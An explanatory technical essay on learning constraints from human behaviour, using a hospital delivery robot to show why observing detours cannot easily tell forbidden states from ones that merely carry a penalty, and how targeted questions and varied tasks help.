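# Using questions, interventions and corrections to tell forbidden states from dispreferred ones

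## What is the difference between a forbidden state and a dispreferred one?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, observes what a person does and estimates what the person is trying to achieve. Much of what it observes is avoidance, such as drivers keeping off the hard shoulder or nurses keeping out of a room with the blind down. People will not do some things whatever they stand to gain, but would do others if avoiding them meant giving up enough. An agent that copies ordinary behaviour can get by for a long time without knowing which kind of thing it is avoiding, as long as avoidance requires little sacrifice.

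A hospital delivery robot might learn its routes by watching the staff. The shortest way from the pharmacy to the operating theatres is a corridor through a ward, but staff always walk around the ward, which takes d extra minutes. The ward may be forbidden, perhaps because the patients there have almost no immune defences and nobody should push a trolley through in any circumstances. Or it may be only dispreferred, perhaps because the patients are asleep, and staff would cut through if the detour were long enough. In that case entering the ward carries a penalty of w minutes, meaning that staff would accept a detour of up to w minutes to keep out.

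A forbidden state is one that the person would not want the agent to enter, whatever the gain. A dispreferred state carries a finite penalty, which the person would accept if avoiding the state were worse. An avoided state's type is either forbidden or dispreferred, and the stakes are what the person gives up by avoiding it, here d. It is best to measure d as the equivalent minutes of delay to an ordinary delivery, since a ten-minute delay to a unit of blood may matter as much as a delay of several hours to clean linen.

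### States, rewards and policies

The usual model for problems like the robot's is a Markov decision process. A state s is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next: where the robot is, what it carries, whether the lift works. An action a leads from one state to another, perhaps with some chance involved. The reward r(s, a) scores each step, and for the robot it can simply be minus one for each minute. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

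max over π of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less, but we can ignore it over a trip of a few minutes.

A penalty changes the reward itself. If the robot pays w on entering the ward, the new reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − w · 1[this step enters the ward]

where 1[…] equals one when the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The robot goes through when d is greater than w, and around when it is smaller.

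A constrained Markov decision process leaves the reward alone. It adds a second quantity, a cost c(s, a), and a threshold ξ on the expected total of that cost:

max over π of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing the constraint and describe this one as among the most popular. Its popularity owes something to a convenient method of solution, which folds the threshold back into the objective at a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

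L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r ] − λ ( E[ Σ γᵗ c ] − ξ )

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the procedure, which raises the multiplier while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. The multiplier settles at the constraint's shadow price, which is roughly how much extra reward the policy could earn if the limit were one unit higher.

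### Three rules that share the name "constraint"

Researchers use the word "constraint" for at least three rules, and they do not always say which.

The strictest kind of constraint is a rule never to enter certain states. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines a set C of forbidden states and counts a path as valid only if no state on it lies in C. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) writes the same rule as an infinite penalty for leaving the allowed set. A forbidden state, as defined above, is a constraint of this kind.

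A budget is looser. Suppose the ward sister will accept a trolley on one delivery in twenty. With a cost of one per entry, that is the constrained process above with ξ = 0.05. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when its threshold is the lowest possible cost, commonly zero, and soft when the threshold is higher. They note that a soft constraint allows even very costly states if the chance of reaching them is small enough.

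The last case is a large finite penalty, which some authors also call a soft constraint, although it only makes a state dispreferred. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) uses the term this way, for a fixed penalty reward that the agent receives at each violation.

A penalty can sometimes replace a budget without changing the robot's routes, but not always. If detours vary in length, the robot does best to use its one entry in twenty on the deliveries with the longest detours, and λ is the detour length at which it stops entering. A penalty of λ minutes then gives the same routes. But suppose every detour takes four minutes. The best policy within the budget is to go through on a random one in twenty deliveries, and λ is four. If a penalty of four minutes replaces the budget, the robot has no reason to prefer either route.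 At 3.9 minutes it always goes through and at 4.1 it never does, so no penalty makes one in twenty the only best choice. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomize, while a constrained one may not, so combining the rewards using the optimal multipliers does not in general solve the constrained problem.

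Replacing a limit with a penalty can change the solution even without randomness. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some ε smaller than one. The answer is x = arcsin ε. If the limit is replaced by a penalty c · sin x, the minimum moves to π/2 when c is below one, which breaks the limit, and to 0 when c is above one, which is stricter than the limit requires. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the constrained and penalised problems become equivalent once the objective includes a strictly convex term, such as a bonus for keeping choices varied. They add that the resulting reward may fail under new dynamics or new constraints.

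A large enough penalty can sometimes work as well as the rule "never enter." If no detour in the building could exceed an hour, a penalty of two hours keeps the robot out. One problem is risk. *SARC* (2026), which proposes a way of governing AI agents, argues that a forbidden act can remain optimal under any finite penalty when the chance of a violation is small next to the payoff. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 minutes, and a route past the ward doors saves four minutes but sends the robot into the ward by accident once in 10,000 trips. The expected penalty is one minute, so the robot takes the route. A larger penalty would stop it from taking this route, but it could still take others where the chance of an accident is smaller.

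*The Weakest Link* (2026) shows that letting the penalty grow without limit gives avoidance with probability one, provided that some policy can satisfy the rule with a finite value. If no policy can, they all score minus infinity and can't be ranked. The robot avoids this problem as long as staying put counts as a policy. Learning the penalty is a more serious problem. An engineer can set it higher than necessary, but a learner has to estimate it from what people do, and explaining their behaviour may require a penalty only slightly above the longest detour they have taken.

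### Noisy choices and what a learner infers from them

So far the staff have been perfect optimisers. Real people misjudge a detour, or forget that the lift is out. Most of the work discussed here therefore assumes noisily rational choice: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Walking around has value −d and entering has value −w. The probability of avoiding the ward is then exp(−βd) divided by the sum of exp(−βd) and exp(−βw), which simplifies to

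P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − d)))

The parameter β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and as β grows they come closer to never erring. Take β = 0.5 per minute and a penalty of ten minutes. Staff then avoid the ward about 95 per cent of the time when the detour takes four minutes, half the time when it takes ten, and about 5 per cent of the time when it takes sixteen. If the ward is forbidden, w is in effect infinite and the probability is one at every d. (A more forgiving model would let people break even firm rules by accident now and then.)

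*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this model with β as a measure of confidence in the demonstrator, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which it predicted human actions well. The model is still an approximation, because it assumes that people's errors decrease smoothly as the difference in value grows, which may not hold when the difference is enormous.

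With a model of choice in hand, the learner can apply Bayes' rule. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this for rewards alone. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes the reward as known and looks for the constraints most likely to explain the demonstrations. A joint posterior covers both. It is the learner's set of probabilities over every combination of constraint set C and reward R, after seeing data D:

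P(C, R | D) ∝ P(D | C, R) · P(C, R)

In the robot's case, the learner already knows the travel time and has to infer whether C contains the ward and, if not, how large w is. Suppose it starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the ward is forbidden, it carries a penalty of ten minutes, or it carries a penalty of two. It then sees one nurse take a four-minute detour. The formula gives that observation a probability of 1, 0.95 and 0.27 under the three hypotheses, which after rescaling have probabilities of 45, 43 and 12 per cent. The small penalty is now much less likely, but the learner still can hardly tell whether the ward is forbidden or carries the large penalty.

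Some existing methods come close to this. Liu and colleagues describe one by Papadimitriou and colleagues that takes the task reward as given and infers both the forbidden set and the size of the penalty. It scores each candidate pair of forbidden set and penalty size by how probable the pair makes the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues warn that the ambiguity grows considerably when the task reward is also unknown.

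### What each mistake costs

Suppose the ward is forbidden, but the robot has learned a five-minute penalty for entering it, which is enough to explain every four-minute detour it has seen. For months it stays out of the ward. Then a lift breaks down and the detour takes twenty minutes, so the robot drives through the ward, which is full of patients without immune defences.

Liu and colleagues give an abstract version of the same example. The shortest path earns 10 but passes through a state that the experts avoid, and they always take the next best path, which earns 9. A penalty of 1 + η on that state, for some small positive η, explains their behavior as well as a prohibition does. In a new setting where the second path earns only 9 − 2η, an agent with the penalty goes through the state, for a net reward of 9 − η, while an agent with the prohibition still avoids it. Which agent is right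 depends on whether the experts considered the state forbidden or were weighing the penalty against the reward. Learned constraints have transferred to new driving tasks better than learned penalties, but that need not hold where the experts were making such a tradeoff.

The opposite mistake is for the robot to learn "never enter" when the patients are only sleeping and w is ten minutes. Suppose the lift is out, the detour takes forty minutes, and the robot is carrying blood for a patient in theatre. A nurse would go straight through, but the robot takes the detour and loses thirty minutes net, or d − w in general. If there is no other way round, it does not deliver the blood at all.

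In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) controlled the heating and ventilation of simulated buildings where each room had to stay within a comfortable temperature range. They imposed this requirement either as a hard rule or as a penalty, and kept everything else the same. The penalty that did best on the training buildings came within 0.2 per cent of the hard rule there. On 48 new buildings it did 3.9 per cent worse on average, and 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price of comfort varies with building and climate. A lower penalty was only 7.5 per cent worse in training but 379 per cent worse on the new buildings, because the controller gave up comfort almost everywhere.

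They then re-scored the runs as if comfort mattered less. Once its weight fell below about a quarter of the original, meeting the requirement was no longer worthwhile and a suitable penalty beat the hard rule, by 28 per cent in the most extreme case. These figures show that a penalty can look fine where someone tuned it and fail badly elsewhere. They aren't evidence of how often human rules are absolute, since hardly anyone thinks a comfortable office is an absolute value.

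Engineers give similar advice. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision, and soft ones where the constraint expresses a preference or the system can recover. Ramirez and colleagues add that stated limits help with accountability, because relaxing one is visible, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. This advice assumes that someone already knows whether a rule should be a hard or a soft constraint.

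### Does every rule have a price?

One could argue that no states are forbidden, that people only attach penalties to states, some of them very large, and that they don't mean "never" literally. The technical version of this view is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than treating it as simply true or false.

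The most important condition here is continuity, a standard axiom of expected-utility theory. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they must find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Let A be a fast delivery, B a slow one and C a trolley in the ward. Someone for whom C is forbidden will choose B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C, so no finite w describes their preferences.

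The opposing view has a long tradition in moral philosophy. Deontologists hold theories about which choices are "morally required, forbidden, or permitted" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007), and they oppose those who judge choices by their consequences. Absolutist deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Cook (2017) identifies what may be the most common objection, that absolutists must let a catastrophe happen whenever breaking the rule is the only way to prevent it. Some absolutists accept this. Others adopt moderate deontology, in which a constraint may be broken when enough is at stake, which corresponds to the robot having a very large w.

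Risk is a problem for absolutists because almost any act has some small chance of breaking a rule. A person who refused all such chances could not wheel a trolley past the ward's doors, but an absolutist who tolerates small risks has to decide where to set the limit. If the limit is 1 per cent, two trips that each carry a 0.9 per cent risk are permissible separately but not together, because their combined risk is about 1.8 per cent. And if some benefit can justify a small risk, it seems that a larger benefit should justify a larger one, until a large enough benefit justifies breaking the rule. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutists can resist this reasoning. Barrington finds that none of the four leading models of absolutist choice meets a set of five reasonable requirements, and proposes another, Filtered Maximization, which gives outcomes a separate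 "duty value" and uses it to filter out acts. If the proposal works, absolute duties are at least coherent under uncertainty. Whether people have any is an empirical question, and what they tell researchers about their absolute values is hard to use as evidence.

The learner often doesn't need to settle the dispute. If no delivery in this hospital could be worth more than 500 minutes, a route that is certain to enter a ward with a penalty of 600 is never worthwhile, and modelling that ward as forbidden gives the right routes whoever is right about ethics. The model needs to be rechecked if the robot moves somewhere with higher stakes, or has to choose between routes that carry only a small risk of entering the ward.

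## Why can watching people not settle which kind of state it is?

After seeing one nurse's detour, the robot considers it almost equally likely that the ward is forbidden and that entering it carries a ten-minute penalty. Staff make many trips a day, but the weak evidence from each one adds up too slowly to be of much use, and under some models of how people choose, it eventually stops adding up.

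### What one more detour is worth

To compare two hypotheses, a learner divides the probability of what it saw under one by the probability under the other. The result is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by it. Staff avoid a forbidden ward with probability one, and the formula for noisily rational choice gives the probability that they avoid a ward with a penalty of w minutes. Each avoidance therefore favours "forbidden" by a factor of

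P(avoid | forbidden) / P(avoid | penalty w) = 1 + exp(−β(w − d))

If the penalty is ten minutes, the detour takes two, and β = 1 per minute, each observed detour multiplies the odds by 1 + e⁻⁸, or about 1.0003. Shifting the odds tenfold then takes about 6,900 detours, which is more than four months of watching at fifty trips a day. With a twenty-minute penalty, it takes about 150 million detours.

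The evidence is weak because staff who merely dislike entering the ward would do so to save two minutes only about once in 3,000 trips, and the learner can only notice that these rare entries don't happen. Even the figure of 6,900 is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody ever enters a forbidden ward by mistake. If people did that once in 3,000 trips, the two hypotheses would predict the same behaviour, and observing any number of two-minute detours could not tell them apart.

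The robot also doesn't know that the alternative to a prohibition is a ten-minute penalty. After n avoidances in a row, a penalty w has a likelihood of roughly exp(−n · exp(−β(w − d))), which is close to zero for penalties well below d + ln(n)/β and close to one for penalties well above it. With β = 1 and two-minute detours, a thousand trips make penalties much under nine minutes implausible, and a million trips raise that figure only to about sixteen. Penalties well above the figure fit about as well as a prohibition does, so how the robot divides its belief among them depends on its prior. If the detour took ten minutes, each avoidance would double the odds against a ten-minute penalty, but a passive observer can't choose the detours.

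### When a limit and a price produce the same behaviour

The difficulty is not peculiar to one ward, as the equivalence that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove makes clear. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure μ, which lists the share of time, discounted, that the policy spends on each pair of a state and an action. A person with limits solves

max over μ in F of rᵀμ − f(μ)

Here r lists the reward of every pair, so rᵀμ is the average reward. The regulariser f is a convex function that usually makes varied choices more attractive. If f is based on entropy, it gives noisily rational choice. The set M contains every occupancy measure that the environment allows, and F is the part of M that satisfies the limits Ψᵀμ ≤ b. Each column of Ψ lists the costs for one constraint, and b holds the thresholds.

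Write RL_F(r) for the set of best solutions within F, and RL_M(r) for the best solutions when there are no limits. Under two conditions,

RL_F(r) = RL_M(r − Ψξ*)

The symbol ξ* is a list of non-negative penalty weights, one for each constraint. It corresponds to the multiplier λ in the Lagrangian above, where ξ was the threshold. The left side describes a person who maximises r within the limits. The right side describes a person with no limits who maximises r minus a penalty for each unit of cost. They behave identically, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them in that environment.

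One of the conditions is Slater's condition, which in its usual form requires some policy that meets every limit with room to spare. The other is that f is strictly convex, which guarantees a single best solution. Without strict convexity only a weaker statement holds:

RL_F(r) ⊆ RL_M(r − Ψξ*)

Every solution of the limited problem still solves the priced one, but the priced problem may have further solutions that break the limit.

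Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with a single state and two actions. Action a1 has a reward of zero, action a2 has a reward of one, and the constraint μ(a2) ≤ 3/4 lets the person choose a2 at most three quarters of the time. With no regulariser, the best policy chooses a2 exactly three quarters of the time. If choosing a2 carries a penalty ξ, the Lagrangian is (1 − ξ)μ(a2) + 3ξ/4. For penalties up to one, its maximum is 1 − ξ/4, reached by always choosing a2. For penalties above one, its maximum is 3ξ/4, reached by never choosing a2. The optimal penalty minimises this maximum, so ξ* = 1. At that penalty, both actions have a net reward of zero, so every mixture is optimal, including always choosing a2, which breaks the constraint.

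With an entropy regulariser and a reward of 2 for a2, a person with no limit would choose a2 88 per cent of the time, so the limit binds and holds them at 75 per cent. Someone with no limit who values a2 at ln 3, or about 1.10, also chooses it 75 per cent of the time. A penalty of 0.90 on a2, the difference between their rewards, makes the two equivalent. A third person who values a2 at 50 and obeys the same limit would also choose it 75 per cent of the time, because extra reward has no effect once the limit binds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, in general, more rewards become compatible with the behaviour whenever a limit binds.

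Even when no state is forbidden, people's behaviour leaves their rewards ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that behaviour determines the reward only up to "potential shaping", however rich the data. Shaping adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and removes it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. If the robot earned five minutes' credit on entering the lift lobby and lost it on leaving, it would take the same routes as before.

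### Why "never enter" is a special case

The equivalence does not carry over directly to a forbidden state. No policy can satisfy a rule of zero entries with room to spare, so Slater's condition fails in its usual form. Under an entropy regulariser, the unconstrained policy gives every action some positive probability, whatever its reward, so a finite penalty can make entries as rare as one likes but cannot rule them out. With a two-minute detour and β = 1, a ten-minute penalty leads to one entry in about 3,000 trips, a twenty-minute penalty to one in 66 million, and a thirty-minute penalty to one in 1.4 trillion.

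In principle, unlimited data could separate a prohibition from any particular penalty, but this depends on the entropy regulariser. In another of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, f is half the squared length of μ, there is no limit, and a1 earns zero while the other action earns two. The best policy never chooses a1. It would be the same if a1 earned −10 or −10,000, so the data give an upper bound on a1's reward but no lower bound.

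If staff choose in this way, they avoid a ward they dislike enough as completely as a forbidden one, and watching them for longer won't show which it is. Which model is right depends on how often people make very bad mistakes, which are so rare that hardly anyone has data on them.

### Can a learner fold the constraint into the reward?

When limits and penalties lead to the same behaviour, a single reward with the penalties built in works only until the environment changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted regions, where the expert could spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each. One learner was given the limits and inferred only the reward. Another learned without the limits, so its reward had to account for them. With a reward that could differ in every cell, the second learner fell 0.010 short of the best achievable value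 in the original setting. When the limits were removed, it fell 0.59 short, compared with 0.0017 for the first learner.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the case where the rule stays in force and the rewards change. Earlier experiments by Hugessen and colleagues had suggested that a learner loses nothing by treating constraints as part of the reward. Yue and colleagues compare two learners that both know the task reward. One adds a correction to that reward, and the other infers a separate cost function for the constraint. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for the second learner by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. The second learner uses the extra samples to estimate which of the actions the expert never takes would have earned more than those it does.

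The correction is easier to learn but, like the barely sufficient penalties described earlier, it can fail when rewards change. Yue and colleagues derive conditions for this failure. Roughly, the new environment must raise the value of the forbidden action, relative to the safe ones, by more than the margin that the correction left. They ran both learners in four gridworlds. The reward at the goal rose from 1 in the original grids to between 2 and 15 in the new ones, and the chance of a random move rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The correction converged faster in the original grids but led to violations in the new ones, where violations under the learned cost function fell to zero.

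This is good evidence that the method can learn a separate constraint when one exists, but not that it can find out whether one exists. The experimenters had made the black cells forbidden, and the method relies on knowing the expert's whole reward. If an untaken action would have earned more, it must break a constraint, since otherwise the expert would have taken it. If the robot reasoned this way and assumed that staff care only about travel time, it would conclude from a single two-minute detour that the ward is forbidden, even if staff avoided it only because the patients were asleep.

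### Watching people do several tasks

Passive data are more useful when people do different tasks under the same rules. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), an early example of this idea, gives the learner the cost function of each task. The learner generates trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrated one, and infers that each must pass through something unsafe. A single task may not be enough to identify what is unsafe. If the shortcut to theatre crosses both a linen store and the ward, either could be the reason for the detour. But if porters on another errand walk through the linen store, the reason must be the ward.

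Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) turn this into a game in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. For each task, one player looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible within a proposed constraint. An opposing player picks the constraint that best separates those policies from the experts'. The rewards are again given, and the constraint is the same in every task. With only one task, the opposing player's easiest solution is to forbid everything the expert didn't do.

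Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but received a penalty for each step inside them. The learner inferred false walls from one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Training a single constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

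The theoretical requirements are heavier. Kim and colleagues need as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs to identify the constraint exactly, up to its scale. The constraint must keep each expert from earning a higher reward, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. A building with 100 locations and four possible moves at each would require 400 policies. They regard exact recovery as too strong a goal and instead guarantee good performance on average, provided that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. That guarantee is reassuring for ordinary deliveries, but much less so when a broken lift forces a longer detour than any before it.

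Even a well-fitted constraint may not be the rule that people had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that this kind of method recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, called a backward reachable tube. If a loaded trolley would roll down a ramp into the ward, staff keep it off the ramp, and the learner marks the ramp as forbidden. A trolley with better brakes could use the ramp safely, so the learned constraint would need adjusting for that trolley.

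All of these methods require known rewards. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that works without them. It assumes that every demonstration is safe, that all demonstrators share the same limits, and that costs are linear in a given set of features. If two policies each keep their expected costs within the limits, any mixture of them does too. The learner therefore treats all mixtures of the demonstrated policies as safe and searches among them for the best one for its new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside this set, some combination of rewards and limits makes the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe.

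In gridworlds of 100 cells, with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only so often, this method always found safe policies, while three versions of inverse reinforcement learning did not. In a simulated road junction, the method needed about 200 demonstrations before its policies achieved high returns. When its optimiser found no policy in the safe set, the car stopped before the junction and got a return of zero. The penalty-based learners usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. They did much worse when the task changed, which Lindner and colleagues suggest was because the learned penalty was no longer the right size.

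Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour can do very badly on a new task. The gridworld results give this some support. An idealised imitator, which picked the best of the demonstrators' own policies, did exactly as well as the new method until the grid's dynamics changed. If no demonstrator ever entered the ward, a robot restricted in this way won't enter it either, so it takes the forty-minute detour with the blood whether the ward is forbidden or only dispreferred.

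Lindner and colleagues also prove that a single penalty shared by all tasks may not exist, even when the rewards are known. Suppose the ward sister's budget of one entry in twenty, with four-minute detours, applies separately to linen and to blood, and a minute's delay matters ten times as much for blood. The penalty would have to be exactly 4 for linen and exactly 40 for blood, so no single penalty explains both. (Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the learned constraint separately for each task.)

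This lets watching tell a constraint from a penalty only when the constraint is a budget. If the rule is "never enter", any penalty of 41 or more also keeps a perfect optimiser out on both errands. More tasks help separate the two only when people happen to give up more than before to stay out. If staff carrying blood take a detour equivalent to 40 ordinary minutes, that single avoidance all but rules out a ten-minute penalty, but it shifts the odds between a constraint and a 60-minute penalty by only about two parts in a billion.

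### Inferring rewards and constraints together

Because of the ambiguity that Liu and colleagues warn about, most work assumes that the reward is observable instead of inferring the reward and constraints together. Even then, several sets of constraints may fit the demonstrations. The usual tie-breaker, according to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), is to look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely. This keeps the learner from forbidding large parts of the building, but a preference for simple answers is no reason to think that people have few rules.

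Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer both the task reward and the constraint by splitting a single learned reward. Their program first estimates one overall reward from the demonstrations. It then searches a set of task rewards that the researchers supply for the one that comes closest to reproducing the behaviour, and treats the remainder as a soft constraint. One of their tasks is carrying an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. They trained on 32 demonstrations and tested the tray task in 6,000 simulated environments. Across three kinds of task, success in new situations was up to 72 per cent higher than with the next best method, and the tray-carrying also worked on a real robot arm.

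The split separates the task from everything else, which is different from separating forbidden states from dispreferred ones. For the tray, the task rewards considered could depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so any concern about tilting had to end up in the remainder. If the hospital robot's task reward covered only travel time, the remainder would include both sleeping patients and patients without immune defences. When Jang and colleagues apply the remainder to a new task, they turn it into a limit, set at the highest cost in the demonstrations. The designers therefore choose to treat the remainder as a limit, rather than inferring this from the data.

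*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* is a more recent attempt (May 2026) in which people share hard constraints but have different preferences. Its main example mixes 20 unlabelled paths across a small grid. Ten come from an expert who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks, and neither can cross water. The algorithm estimates which type of expert produced each path and fits a reward to each type. It then looks at the states nobody visited, adds one to the forbidden set if doing so makes the observed paths sufficiently more likely, and repeats the process.

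On a grid of 25 cells, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume one kind of expert. Modelling two kinds of expert does not seem to explain much of the improvement. In a separate comparison over 50 random datasets, a version that modelled only one kind had an error of 0.027 and the full version had an error of 0.023, a difference smaller than the spread between datasets. The algorithm also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither expert had any reason to go there.

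The user sets the threshold for "sufficiently more likely", usually between 0.01 and 2, on the average gain in log-likelihood per path. According to the paper, a threshold set too low makes the method treat a tile that the experts merely disliked as forbidden. In the robot example, the result also depends heavily on the reward model. If the model has no term for the ward, it predicts that staff will take a two-minute detour only 12 per cent of the time, and forbidding the ward gains 2.1 per trip, which is above the usual range. If the model already includes a ten-minute penalty, forbidding the ward gains only 0.0003 per trip, which is below the range. Because the gain is an average, 69,000 trips lead to the same answer as 69. A Bayesian learner would add up the gains, but at 0.0003 per trip it would again need about 6,900 trips to shift the odds tenfold.

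## What kind of question can tell the two apart?

The robot learned little from two-minute detours because staff would have taken them under almost any penalty for entering the ward. In a useful question, the person chooses between entering the ward and taking a detour that adds more time than a plausible penalty. To test for a penalty of ten minutes, the robot needs a detour that adds more than ten.

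With β = 1 per minute, someone who puts a ten-minute penalty on entering the ward takes a twelve-minute detour with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12, while someone for whom the ward is forbidden always takes it. Observing one such detour therefore favours "forbidden" by a factor of 8.4, as much as observing about 6,300 two-minute detours. The factor is about 150 for a fifteen-minute detour and 22,000 for a twenty-minute one.

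This evidence counts only against a ten-minute penalty. Someone with a penalty of 100 minutes would almost certainly refuse at twelve minutes too, so the refusal barely helps us tell whether the ward is forbidden or carries a 100-minute penalty.

### Why a yes shows more than a no

If a nurse takes the trolley through the ward to save twelve minutes, and this isn't a mistake, the ward is not forbidden in that situation. The robot also learns that the penalty for entering the ward is probably less than twelve minutes. If the nurse refuses, the robot learns only that the penalty is probably more than twelve minutes, which is consistent with a prohibition but also with many finite penalties.

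Mistakes make both entries and refusals weaker evidence, but an entry is still stronger evidence than a refusal. If people enter a forbidden ward by accident once in a hundred trips, then at twelve minutes an entry favours the ten-minute penalty by 88 to 1, while a refusal favours the prohibition by only about 8 to 1.

When a person accepts something, they accept it only for that situation. The robot's load is part of its state, so a nurse who lets it carry blood through the ward has shown that "in the ward with blood" is not forbidden. The hospital may still absolutely forbid taking dirty linen through.

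Bayes' rule shows how much a refusal is worth when the robot does not know the penalty. If the ward is forbidden, a refusal has probability one. If it is dispreferred, a person who never errs refuses exactly when w is greater than d. So

odds of "forbidden" after a refusal = odds before / P(w > d)

Here P(w > d) is the probability the robot gives to a penalty above d, supposing that the ward is dispreferred. (For people who err, the robot replaces it with the average probability of avoidance over all the penalties it considers possible. This makes little difference if those penalties are spread over a range much wider than 1/β.)

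The result depends heavily on the robot's prior over penalties. The table starts from even odds and compares two such priors. In one, penalties follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. In the other, they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000 minutes.

| Detour refused | Odds of "forbidden", exponential prior | Odds of "forbidden", logarithmic prior |
|---|---|---|
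| 12 minutes | 3.3 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 40 minutes | 55 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 100 minutes | 22,000 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

A robot with the exponential prior is almost certain that the ward is forbidden after one refusal at 100 minutes. With the logarithmic prior, a refusal at 1,000 minutes brings the odds of a prohibition only to 4 to 1. Asking again at the same stakes doesn't help much, since the refusal has already ruled out most penalties below that level. The robot has to ask about higher stakes, but it can stop at the value of the most urgent delivery. Above that value, the difference between a penalty and a prohibition matters only for routes with a small risk of entering the ward.

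### Changing the reward or closing a route

One way to raise the stakes is to offer a larger reward for entering the state. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who has the same private rewards across many tasks. Each task adds a known reward, and the person maximises the sum.

In the easiest version, the learner designs the tasks. In every state, the person can stay for good or move to a reference state worth zero. Staying shows that the private reward plus the task's bonus is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. The learner then adjusts the bonus and tries again, halving the range of possible rewards each time. Since one demonstration covers every state, the number of tasks depends only on the precision ε, growing in proportion to log(1/ε).

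In the hospital, the learner might offer staff a bonus worth 250 minutes for going through the ward, then offer 125 if they accept or 375 if they refuse. If the penalty lies between 0 and 500 minutes, nine such offers are enough to find it to within a minute.

The proof assumes a known limit on the size of the private rewards, which excludes forbidden states. Someone for whom the ward is forbidden would turn down all nine offers, and the learner would conclude that the penalty is between 499 and 500 minutes. Without the assumed limit, the same answers show only that the penalty is at least 499 minutes. The proof also assumes that people choose perfectly. After one wrong answer, this kind of search continues in the wrong half of the range and never returns to the correct half.

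A learner usually can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also allow tasks to arrive in any order, including one chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards that contains the true ones, and treats the rewards at its centre as correct. After each mistake, it discards the half that conflicts with the demonstration and fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest.

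With n unknown rewards, the learner makes at most on the order of n² log(n/ε) mistakes, and no method can guarantee fewer than the order of n log(1/ε). For ten rewards between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound in the proof is about 1,065 mistakes. That is a worst case, but the guarantee is too weak for a hospital where one trip through the ward could kill someone. The learner may also stop making mistakes without learning the rewards, for example if the same task comes up every day.

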